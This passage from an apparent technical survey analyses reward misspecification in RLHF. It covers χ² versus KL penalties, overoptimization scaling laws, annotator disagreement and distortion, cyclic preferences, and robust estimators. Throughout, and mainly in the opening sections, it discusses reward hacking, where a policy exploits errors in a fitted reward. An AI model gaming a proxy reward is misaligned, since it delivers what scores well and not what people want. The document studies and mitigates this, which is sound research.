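Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related improvement guarantee for sequential problems, assuming that the fitted and true rewards have correlation ρ under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty weight in Laidlaw et al.'s method as the standard deviation of the fitted reward times √(1 − ρ²), so a less reliable reward gets a stronger penalty. In the 2024 paper's experiments on several reward-hacking benchmarks, the χ² penalty was less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty and often led to a higher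 true reward.

The χ² penalty works better because it measures the right thing. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π changes the average error by at most v·√X(π). Take any policy π_c that we would like to match, and let π̂ maximize the χ²-penalized fitted reward. Then

E_π_c[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ v·√X(π_c) + β·X(π_c)/2 + [v·√X(π̂) − β·X(π̂)/2].

The last bracket is the error term for the learned policy minus its penalty. It is at most v²/(2β), however far π̂ moves from the reference policy. With β = v/√X(π_c), the whole bound becomes 2v·√X(π_c). The same argument fails with a KL penalty because the bracket then subtracts β·K(π̂), and a policy can make X(π̂) very large while keeping K(π̂) small.

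Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two risky responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a worthless response otherwise. One risky response is worth 1 and the other 0. With constant probability the data contain neither, so the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, the KL policy with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05 chooses the risky response worth 0 96% of the time. Even at its best β, the KL policy loses 0.03 relative to the safe response, whereas the χ² policy at β = 0.25 loses 0.001. Tuning β therefore reduces the KL policy's loss in this example, but they also give a more elaborate construction in which no β works.

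The practical method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so that the objective combines the χ² and KL penalties. It was tested on summarization with a one-billion-parameter language model and GPT-4o as judge. With β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. These experiments are preliminary and cover only one task, but χPO's advantage appears when the penalty is weak or training is long, as the theory predicts.

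### Does the χ² guarantee survive misspecification?

As stated, the theorem does not cover misspecified rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the combined penalty. They note that this is equivalent to assuming that the reward class contains the true reward. *SquareχPO* (2025), which extends the method to private and corrupted labels, makes the same assumption.

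The proof uses this assumption only to show that the average squared error under the reference policy shrinks like 1/n. The rest of the proof holds for any v, as the derivation above shows. Under misspecification, v approaches the error of the limiting fit, and a gap of up to 2v·√X(π_c) remains.

For linear rewards, we can combine this with the earlier bound on the limiting fit. Suppose both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy. The root-mean-square error in reward differences is then at most ε·(2 + 1/(2κ)), and v is smaller by a factor of √2. The remaining gap is at most

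√2·ε·(2 + 1/(2κ))·√X(π_c).

With κ = 0.2, this is about 6.4ε·√X(π_c). It has no factor of √d because it doesn't depend on the fitted reward being right on every response. If X(π_c) = 9, the loss is at most about 19ε, even with 4,096 features. The pointwise error of the fitted reward could be as large as 81ε, even with the best possible comparisons.

This protection depends on how the compared pairs are chosen. In the four-response instance, A–B and A–D comparisons give v = 0.43, and the bound for the policy that always outputs D is 1.5, which is uninformative. If annotators instead compare pairs sampled from the reference policy, v falls to 0.037 and the bound to 0.13.

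The χ² guarantee is strong against policies that the reference policy covers well, but vacuous against a policy that gives an excellent response the reference policy rarely produces. If π_c always gives one response, and that response has probability p under π_ref, √X(π_c) is about 1/√p. For a probability of one in a million, this is about 1,000, whereas √(2K) in the earlier bound for uniformly small errors is only 5.3.

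A better algorithm cannot avoid this loss if the only information about the reward model's error is its average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, allow the error to come from any source and prove that every algorithm loses at least ¼·√(C·v²) on some problem with root-mean-square error v, where C ≥ 16 is an upper bound on 1 + X(π_c). They also give a χ²-based method of selecting among sampled responses that matches this lower bound up to constants. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds the KL penalty worse in the worst case, but notes that the difference stays limited when the policy class doesn't allow large departures from the reference policy.

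### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from the reference policy. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, then scored the policies optimized against those proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference, both under reinforcement learning and under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

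For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold reward with the formula d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy and its data. The fitted gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed, independent errors would not cause this decline, and attribute it to dependence between the error and the true reward.

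Huang, Block and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The performance of their χ²-based method levelled off as the number of samples grew.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

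σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit involving K is the earlier sub-Gaussian bound applied to the true reward. The other limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The policy can at best pick the maximum of about 2pM normal variables. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to log(pM), since moving further from the reference policy helps little and risks overoptimization.

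To test the dependence on M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward over all n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a line in log M explained 99.0%, and a line in √M explained 80.3%. The results for this proxy therefore barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms, but √(log M) was more clearly the better fit for the larger proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

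The theorem explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy equal to the average true reward given the data, and show that for any policy based on those data, the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward. Increasing one therefore increases the other, at any KL divergence. The decline in the experiments must come from proxies that lack this property.

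The law also depends on the rewards of different responses being independent. If the reward is linear and correctly specified, comparisons of some responses provide information about the value of others, and enough data would remove the limit involving M. When the linear reward is misspecified, the fit still converges as data grows, so the peak gain must eventually stop growing, even though √(log M) does not. Over the experiment's range, a slowly flattening curve could be hard to distinguish from √(log M).

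## Preferences that no single reward explains

So far, the misspecification has mostly been a nonlinear true reward, with choices that still followed the Bradley–Terry formula. We can isolate the effect of a wrong formula by giving every response its own feature. A linear reward can then assign any value to any response, so the approximation error ε is zero and any remaining problem comes from how people choose.

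### Choices that follow another link

Suppose the annotators from the opening section, who click at random in one comparison out of ten, compare three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 6. They prefer the middle response to the worst 70.8% of the time, the best to the middle 94.4% of the time, and the best to the worst 94.8% of the time. If they compare all pairs equally often, the limiting fit gives rewards of 0, 0.80 and 3.33. The gap between the worst and middle responses shrinks from 1 to 0.80, and the gap between the middle and best shrinks from 5 to 2.53. Large gaps shrink more because random clicks keep the log-odds of every preference below 2.94.

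The ranking is still right, and there is a general reason for this. Suppose both responses in a comparison are independent draws from a distribution μ, and write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that y wins, with p(y ≻ y) = ½. When every response has its own weight, the limiting fit satisfies, for every y,

Σ_y′ μ(y′) · σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) · p(y ≻ y′).

The right-hand side is the average probability that y beats an opponent drawn from μ. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r̂(y) for every response, so the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win probability. If all annotators share a link that increases with the reward difference, a better response wins more often against every opponent, so the ranking is correct.

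This argument works only if every response is compared with the same mix of other responses. Suppose instead that four responses have true rewards 0, 3, 6 and 10, and that annotators compare the first with the second, the second with the third, and the first with the fourth. These pairs form no loop, so the fit matches all three log-odds exactly. The third response's fitted reward is the sum of two log-odds of 2.28, or 4.56. The fourth's comes from a single comparison and is only 2.94, which ranks it below the third although its true reward is 4 higher.

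When there are fewer features than responses, a wrong link function can make the fitted reward rank responses incorrectly even under independent draws, because the responses share weights. The ranking is still correct if the true reward is linear and the feature difference z is normally distributed with mean zero. The average of z given the true reward difference t is then t times a fixed vector, so the whole gradient vanishes at cθ* for some scale c. The fit recovers the direction of θ* and gets only its length wrong. A language model's features are not guaranteed to have this distribution.

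### The policy needs the scale too

A policy that maximizes the reward depends only on how the reward ranks the responses, but the Gibbs policy depends on r̂/β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. In the example with true rewards 0, 1 and 6, take β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The policy trained on the fitted reward gives the best response 90% of the time instead of 99%, and its regularized gap is 0.16. Multiplying the fitted reward by 1.8 reduces the gap to about 0.001, so most of the gap came from the scale. A developer who doesn't know the link function can't determine this factor from the comparisons alone.

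*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing the average KL divergence from the reference policy instead of β. Rescaling the reward then leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because β changes in proportion. By the Gibbs formula, the optimal policy's log ratios log(π*/π_ref) for two responses differ by their true reward difference divided by β. If the preference probability is an unknown increasing function of the reward difference, it is therefore also an unknown increasing function of the difference in log ratios, with β absorbed into the unknown link.

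The policy can therefore be learned without specifying a link, and Kallus gives three methods. The first finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing link that makes the recorded choices most probable, then keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. This converges to the right policy, but the loss surface can be rough. The second estimates the link by regressing the choices on the difference in log ratios, and is designed so that errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect. The third treats the task as a ranking problem and does not estimate the link. Kallus tested the methods on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 language model, and presents both experiments as proofs of concept.

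An unknown link also makes the reward harder to identify. In the three-response example, any rewards 0, a and b with 0 < a < b − a reproduce all three win probabilities exactly under some increasing link, so more data on those pairs would not help. Kallus shows that a rich enough set of responses removes the ambiguity. Reward differences add along a chain of responses, and if the differences are finely enough spaced, only a linear rescaling preserves all these sums.

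The method replaces one assumption of the Bradley–Terry model and keeps the others. The policy class must contain the optimal policy, so for linear rewards the true reward must still be linear. The bound on the policy's error also assumes a minimum probability for every response the reference policy can give, and this minimum is extremely small for long texts. Finally, the same link function must apply to all pairs, which often fails when annotators disagree.

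### Annotators who disagree

Some disagreement among annotators is harmless. Suppose each annotator's utility for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses. The probability that y beats y′ then depends only on the difference between their average utilities, so the disagreement only changes the link function that maps this difference to a probability. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that under mild conditions on the distribution of the deviations, the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility.

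Their example of harmful disagreement is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the other users. The table gives numbers for this example, assuming that choices in each group follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that all pairs are compared equally often.

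| Response | Utility, high income (80%) | Utility, low income (20%) | Average utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| One sentence | 0.5 | 5 | 1.4 | −0.11 |
| Full explanation | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | −0.23 |

Pooled over both groups, "no mention" beats "one sentence" 49.9% of the time, and "one sentence" beats "full explanation" equally often. But "no mention" beats "full explanation" 58.5% of the time, whereas a single reward consistent with the first two rates would predict a nearly even split. This average of two Bradley–Terry models is therefore not a Bradley–Terry model. The fitted reward also reverses the order of average utility, so a policy that maximized it would never mention the grant.

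The fitted reward tracks the average win probability, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identify with the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others each voter ranks below it. They prove the result for pairs drawn uniformly, and the equation for the limiting fit extends it to independent draws from any μ. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, each one contributes only the response's percentile in their own ranking. A low-income student who badly needs the information then counts no more than one who mildly prefers it. With Bradley–Terry noise, the fitted reward reflects some of the intensity of preferences, because people choose more consistently when they care more. But beyond a utility difference of about 5, the choice is nearly certain, so further intensity has almost no effect.

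The fitted reward can also go against the majority. Suppose 51% of annotators rank response 1 first and the other 49% rank it last, while 99% prefer response 2 to response 3. Response 1 beats each of the others in 51% of comparisons, and it also has the highest average utility if its supporters prefer it strongly enough. But the fitted reward ranks response 2 first because it wins 74% of its comparisons on average, mostly because it almost always beats response 3.

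Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other deterministic method of fitting a reward to the same comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related finding that identifying the types of annotators in a mixture requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

Hidden disagreement can come from different instructions as well as different people. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of chatbot replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and a single reward model trained on all the data isn't given the instruction behind each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of cases, one trained only on the harmlessness data in 3.7%, and one trained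 on both in 25.1%. They then trained a model that assigns each reply a distribution of scores. Judging replies by the bottom 1% of that distribution lowered the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, against 68.2% for the standard model. The comparisons therefore contained some information about the disagreement, even without labels for the two instructions.

### How much average utility can be lost

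If the true reward is average utility, RLHF can lose some of it when users disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as a ratio. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(ω·(u(y) − u(y′))), so a larger ω means that choices follow utility more reliably. They write ω as β and call it a temperature, but it is unrelated to the KL weight. A method's distortion is the highest average utility of any policy within the permitted KL divergence, divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns. This ratio is for the worst-case population and assumes unlimited comparisons.

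Their analysis rests on how far σ departs from a straight line. A small utility difference d moves the win probability away from one half by about ωd/4, while the largest possible difference, 1, moves it by only σ(ω) − ½. The ratio of these two effects per unit of utility is

Γ(ω) = (ω/2) · (1 + e^(−ω))/(1 − e^(−ω)),

which is close to 1 for small ω and close to ω/2 for large ω. If users choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, ω is 4.6 and Γ is 2.34.

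With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below Γ when there are many responses. For example, let ω = 10 and suppose that 4.76% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. These group sizes, which follow a formula in Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make the two responses in any comparison equally likely to win. No amount of data can then identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other.

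Without a KL constraint, RLHF returns the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most Γ², and that for large ω it is at least about ω on some populations. The bound is squared because their proof compares both the Borda winner and the truly best response with the average opponent, and each comparison can contribute a factor of Γ. In the college example, dividing the utilities by 10 gives ω = 10, and always omitting the grant has a distortion of 2.5 on that population, below the upper bound of 25.

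### A constraint that makes the loss exponential

The KL constraint can make the distortion much worse, because the policy may have to choose between responses that the comparisons hardly distinguish. Gölz and colleagues construct a population for which the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially in ω. The following version has ω = 10.

| Response | Utility, 99.9% of users | Utility, 0.1% of users | Average utility | Probability under μ | Probability under π_ref |
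|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0999 | 0.00001 | about ½ |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | about ½ |
| Favourite | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.99998 | e^(−139) |

Annotators compare Mild and Niche almost exclusively with Favourite, and both nearly always lose. The one user in a thousand who loves Niche picks it over Favourite every time, but picks Mild over Favourite only half the time. Niche therefore wins 0.105% of its comparisons with Favourite, while Mild wins 0.062%. Mild would beat Niche in 73% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to affect the fit, so the fitted reward is about 0.5 higher for Niche than for Mild.

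Favourite has by far the highest fitted reward, but it is as improbable under the reference policy as the 200-token text in the opening section, so the Gibbs policy almost never outputs it. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy outputs Niche 99.4% of the time. Its average utility is 0.0016, down from 0.05 for the reference policy. A policy that favoured Mild at the same KL divergence would average 0.099, about 60 times as much.

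The ratio grows exponentially because, for larger ω, the minority can shrink in proportion to e^(−ω) and still lift Niche above Mild. The policy's loss in average utility is at most about 1/ω, since Mild's utility is about 1/ω in this construction. The ratio becomes so large because the achieved utility approaches zero. Measured by the true-reward gap, this population is an ordinary failure, though the policy loses nearly all the utility it could have achieved.

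The exponential bound relies on a comparison distribution very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two are the same. They also prove that if the responses in a pair are not drawn independently, no function of ω bounds the distortion of RLHF.

### Is mismatch to blame?

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) answers the open question for a modified version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards before training the policy. Let B be an upper bound on the log density ratio between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. In what it calls a representative regime of KL strength, the paper proves matching upper and lower bounds of order ωB on the distortion, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are identical, the distortion is of order ω, so the ωB rate can't be meant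 literally at B = 0, where it would be zero. The paper concludes that the exponential loss is a consequence of the mismatch between the two distributions and not a basic property of RLHF.

Brodkey and colleagues state that the matched result requires ω ≥ 1, both responses drawn independently from the reference policy, and unlimited comparisons. They add that the result matches the best possible distortion only up to a constant factor.

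| Result | KL constraint | Source of compared responses | Fitted reward | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gölz and colleagues | none | independent draws from any μ | unclipped | at most Γ² |
| Gölz and colleagues | yes | μ far from π_ref | unclipped | exponential in ω on some populations |
| Oko and colleagues | yes, in one regime | log density ratio at most B | clipped | order ωB, up to logarithms |
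| Oko and colleagues | yes | drawn from π_ref | clipped | order ω |

These results do not contradict each other, since the exponential example has both a large mismatch and unclipped rewards. But mismatch is probably not the whole explanation. One instance of the same construction has ω = 20, a minority of one user in 20 million, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for Mild and for Niche under μ, and a probability of e^(−450) for Favourite under the reference policy. At β = 0.04, unclipped RLHF loses a factor of more than 300,000, while ωB is about 9,000. A different constant would not close the gap for all ω, because the loss in this construction can grow exponentially in ω while B grows only like ω². So the clipping, or the restriction to one regime of KL strength, must explain part of the difference.

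Clipping could help if it raises every very low reward to a common floor. Mild and Niche would then be tied, so the policy would keep the reference policy's even split between them and lose only about half of the achievable utility. The reward difference that clipping removes came from a few wins against a response that the policy could never produce.

The rate ωB guarantees less as B grows. A summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers describes the loss under mismatch as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but small differences per token accumulate over long texts. If the model that wrote the compared responses makes each token of some 200-token text 1.1 times as likely as the reference policy does, the log density ratio for that text is already 19. With ω = 4.6, ωB is then 88, which guarantees very little. Developers who want the stronger result should sample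 the compared responses from the reference policy itself, which the earlier bounds on average error also favoured.

### Preferences in a cycle

In the mixtures above, every user had consistent utilities. Suppose now that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 0.8. Maximum likelihood still returns a reward, but that reward depends on how often annotators compare each pair.

For each pair, multiply its share of the comparisons by the difference between the actual and the predicted win probability of the response that usually wins. Setting the gradient to zero requires these three products to be equal. If all pairs are equally common, equal rewards for X, Y and Z satisfy this. If X–Y and Y–Z each make up 45% of the comparisons and Z–X only 10%, the solution is

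r̂(X) = 2·log 2 ≈ 1.39, r̂(Y) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, r̂(Z) = 0.

The fit predicts that X beats Y two times in three, so the product for that pair is 0.45 · (0.80 − 0.67) = 0.06, and it is the same for Y–Z. For the rare pair, the fit predicts that Z beats X only 20% of the time, so the product is again 0.10 · (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.06. The fit gets this pair backwards because the pair is rare, so the error adds little to the average loss. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy gives X 76% of the time, although people prefer Z to X four times out of five.

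If X–Y is the rare pair instead, Y ranks first, and if Y–Z is rare, Z ranks first. The same annotator preferences can therefore put any of the three responses first. The choice of pairs also changed the fit in the four-response instance of the earlier sections, but there the fits could be compared with a true reward. Here there is no true reward, so more or better comparisons cannot show which of the three fits is best. Nash formulations define the solution as a policy that no other policy beats on average, so they do not need to fit a reward.

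Collecting new comparisons from the current policy does not help either. Suppose the policy almost always gives X. Nearly all informative comparisons then involve X, so Z, which beats X, gets the highest fitted reward. With β = 0.2 and a uniform reference policy, the next policy gives Z 99.9% of the time. The following round favours Y, and the one after that returns to X.

Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every individual is consistent. If one third of users rank the responses X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X and the last third Z, X, Y, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, and average utility is still well defined. But in any mixture of rankings, the probabilities of "X beats Y", "Y beats Z" and "Z beats X" add up to at most 2, because a single ranking can agree with at most two of these statements. The same limit holds for mixtures of Bradley–Terry users, whose choice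 probabilities are averages over random rankings. The sum is 2.4 when each probability is 0.8, and 2.57 in the constructed table from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If the same population judged all three pairs, no mixture of users with their own rewards could produce either set of preferences, and there is no average utility for a fitted reward to approximate.

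## Guarantees that do not assume a linear Bradley–Terry reward

Learning theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it holds without assuming that the model is correct, but they use the word for different kinds of guarantee. In agnostic estimation, the fitted reward predicts people's choices almost as well as the best linear reward. With an agnostic benchmark, the learned policy scores almost as well on the true objective as the best policy in some class. A third approach uses no reward and measures a policy by how often people prefer its responses, which still makes sense when preferences are cyclic.

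### Competing in log-loss

Take the expected log-loss L(θ) that maximum likelihood approaches with unlimited data, and let θ̂ minimize the average loss over n comparisons among weights of length at most B. If the features have length at most 1, then however people choose,

E[L(θ̂)] ≤ min over ‖θ‖ ≤ B of L(θ) + 4B/√n.

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares the estimate with the weights that an oracle who knew the whole distribution would pick.

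To prove it, write L_n for the average loss on the data and θ_B for the best allowed weights. Since θ̂ minimizes L_n, its excess loss is at most [L(θ̂) − L_n(θ̂)] + [L_n(θ_B) − L(θ_B)]. The second bracket averages zero because θ_B does not depend on the data. The first is at most the largest value of L − L_n over all allowed weights. Because −log σ(u) never changes faster than u, a standard symmetrization argument bounds the average of that maximum by twice the average of

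max over ‖θ‖ ≤ B of (1/n) · Σ_i ±θᵀz_i,

where the signs are coin flips. This maximum is B times the length of (1/n)·Σ ±z_i. Each z_i has length at most 2, so its average is at most 2B/√n.

The proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of features. For large n, the excess is usually smaller than the bound. Its average, by the sandwich formula, is about trace(J⁻¹V)/(2n), which equals d/(2n) when the model is correctly specified.

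A reward with small excess log-loss can still yield a policy with a large regularized gap. In the four-response instance with A–B and A–D comparisons, the limiting fit has zero excess log-loss, but its Gibbs policy has a regularized gap of 0.60 at β = 0.1. The reward (0, 0.9), which rates C correctly, has a small positive excess, so enough comparisons rule it out.

More generally, the curvature of the loss gives (κ/2)·‖θ − θ_∞‖²_Σ ≤ L(θ) − L(θ_∞). If the excess loss is small, the estimate θ is close to the limiting fit θ_∞, as measured on the compared pairs. The inequality doesn't establish how good the limiting fit is, or how the estimate behaves on pairs that annotators rarely saw.

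### Competing with the best policy in a class

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, distinguish regret against the best policy in a class from regret against the true optimum. Agnostic algorithms achieve low regret against the best policy in the class without any assumption about the rewards. If the class contains only poor policies, however, an algorithm can match the best of them and still perform poorly.

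Let V(π) be the true objective, including the KL penalty, and suppose the learner maximizes an estimate V̂ over a class of policies. For any π_c in the class,

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π_c) − V̂(π_c)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first bracket concerns a fixed policy, so it is small if the data cover π_c. The second is harder to control, since the learner chose π̂ partly because V̂ overestimates its value. A guarantee against an agnostic benchmark therefore requires an estimate that is accurate on the responses the learned policy generates, and minimizing log-loss on the compared pairs does not ensure this. In the four-response instance, some linear reward has a nearly optimal Gibbs policy, but maximum likelihood on A–B and A–D pairs does not select that reward.

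### Regression that ignores small disagreements

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for squared loss. The learner fits a function to data from one distribution and is evaluated on another, whose density is at most C times that of the first. They prove that even with unlimited data and a function in the class that is within ε of the truth everywhere, least squares can have a mean squared error of almost Cε² on the second distribution.

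The construction needs only two candidate functions. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere. One candidate is off by 0.05 on every input, and the other is off by slightly less than 0.5 on 1% of inputs and correct on the rest. Both have a mean squared error of about 0.0025, but the second's is slightly lower, so least squares picks it. If the new distribution produces only inputs from that 1%, the error rises to about 0.25. Log-loss behaves similarly because it is roughly a weighted squared error when errors are small.

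Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares each pair of functions f and g by subtracting g's squared loss from f's, using only the inputs where f and g differ by at least a threshold τ. It then selects the f whose largest difference over all g is smallest. In the example with τ = 0.15, the two functions differ by that much only on the 1%, where the first is far better, so the second function's many small gains elsewhere no longer offset its large error.

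The argument works in general. Let f̄ be within ε of the truth everywhere and take τ = 3ε. Where f is within τ of f̄, it is within 4ε of the truth, so ignoring those inputs is safe. Where they differ by more, f̄ is always closer to the truth, so f cannot win the comparison. For a finite class of N functions, the mean squared error on the new distribution is then at most

17ε² + O(C·log(N/δ)/n).

C now multiplies only the sampling term, which vanishes as n grows.

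Amortila and colleagues apply this to ordinary reinforcement learning, without comparisons or a KL penalty. But their theorem allows binary outcomes, so we can apply it to comparisons by fitting the win probabilities σ(θᵀz) with squared loss, using a fine grid of weights θ to make the class finite. Let ε now be the approximation error of the reward. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the closest linear reward predicts every win probability to within ε/2, as shown earlier.

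In the four-response instance, suppose one comparison in 10,000 is between A and C, and the rest are split evenly between A–B and A–D. Even with unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives C a reward of 0.98, above D's 0.9. Disagreement-based regression with τ = 0.075 and weights of length at most 2 ignores the A–B pairs, because no two plausible fits differ by that much on them. With unlimited data, it gives C a reward of at most 0.15 and D a reward of at least 0.72.

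A bound on the Gibbs policy follows if true and fitted rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the compared responses come from the reference policy. A Gibbs policy is then at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy to give any response. We compare both π̂ and π* with π_ref, then divide by κ to turn win probabilities into rewards. With unlimited data, the regularized gap is at most about 4.1ε/κ, which is about 21ε at every β when κ = 0.2. The corresponding bound for maximum likelihood, from the section on staying close to the reference policy, is about 10ε at β = 1 but 940ε at β = 0.1, so the method improves the guarantee when β is small.

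But that is also when it needs the most data. The sampling term is small only once n is well above exp(1/β)·d/ε², up to constants and logarithms. With β = 0.1, d = 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, that threshold is about 900 billion comparisons.

The large sample size also explains why the result doesn't contradict the √d lower bounds. In the hidden-response problem, a policy that always chooses one of k equally likely responses has a density ratio of k, so by the time the sampling term is small, annotators have seen the hidden response many times. Amortila and colleagues describe the same divide in reinforcement learning. An efficient learner can avoid amplification if coverage means a bounded density ratio, but not if it only means that the data span the features.

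The method searches over all pairs of functions and uses a discontinuous filter, and Amortila and colleagues say it does not appear to be computationally tractable. They leave infinite classes and other losses as open questions.

### When the size of the error is unknown

The threshold τ depends on ε, which a developer does not know. Amortila and colleagues show that a developer can choose τ from the data with essentially the same guarantee. The online algorithm of Hong and colleagues also requires the misspecification level as an input.

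For linear contextual bandits, Foster and colleagues removed this requirement. Their algorithm has regret of order

d√T·log T + ε_T·√d·T,

where ε_T is the root-mean-square over rounds of the worst error among the actions available in that round. It can be much smaller than the pointwise error, since actions that never become available do not count. Apart from logarithms, this matches what earlier methods achieved with a known error level.

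The error level is hard to estimate directly because it depends on the mean losses of actions the learner has not tried. Foster and colleagues instead run several copies of a base algorithm, each tuned to a different error level, and a master algorithm learns which copies to favour. The base algorithm needs a regression method that predicts losses well as inputs arrive one at a time, in any order.

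*Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) gives a regret bound of order d²√T + √d·εT, again without knowing ε, for linear bandits whose losses may change adversarially. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) proposes an adaptive algorithm built on ordinary regression over past data. Its motivating example is a simple two-action problem in which an existing method, FALCON+, fails because the rewards are not linear.

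All of this work assumes that the learner observes rewards or losses directly and has no KL penalty. Hong and colleagues say that existing misspecification models, including Li and Yang's local model, do not account for the Gibbs benchmark. Combining the master algorithm with a KL penalty seems plausible because the regularized objective is concave in the policy, so a mixture of policies does at least as well as its components do on average. The master's own learning would add regret of order √T, far more than the logarithmic regret of the realizable case, but under misspecification a term proportional to T dominates for large T.

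### Correcting a wrong preference model

If we know which policy produced the compared responses, we can correct for a wrong preference model instead of looking for a better one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, do this for the total preference of a policy π, the probability that a response from π beats one from π_ref. They assume both responses in each comparison are independent draws from π_ref.

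Their estimator starts from any preference model p̂ and uses it to predict how often π would beat the responses in the data. It then adds a correction. For a comparison of y₁ with y₂, let b be 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise. The correction is

½ · [π(y₁)/π̂_ref(y₁) − π(y₂)/π̂_ref(y₂)] · (b − p̂(y₁ ≻ y₂)),

where π̂_ref is the developer's estimate of the reference policy. The last factor is the model's prediction error on a real choice, and the weights in front show how much that choice matters for π. Taking expectations, we find that the bias of the estimate is

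E[(π_ref(y)/π̂_ref(y) − 1) · (p(y ≻ y′) − p̂(y ≻ y′))], with y from π and y′ from π_ref.

This product is zero if either factor is zero everywhere, which is why statisticians call such estimators doubly robust. In RLHF, developers often sample the compared responses from a reference policy whose probabilities they can compute. The first factor is then zero, so a misspecified linear reward causes no bias.

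Suppose a developer has the bad reward model from the four-response instance, fitted to A–B and A–D pairs, and collects new comparisons from the uniform reference policy. The old model predicts that a policy that always outputs C would beat the reference policy 62% of the time, and one that always outputs D would beat it 59% of the time. The true win rates are 44% and 65%. The corrected estimates are right on average, and with 1,000 new comparisons the standard error for D is about 0.02, so the developer would choose D.

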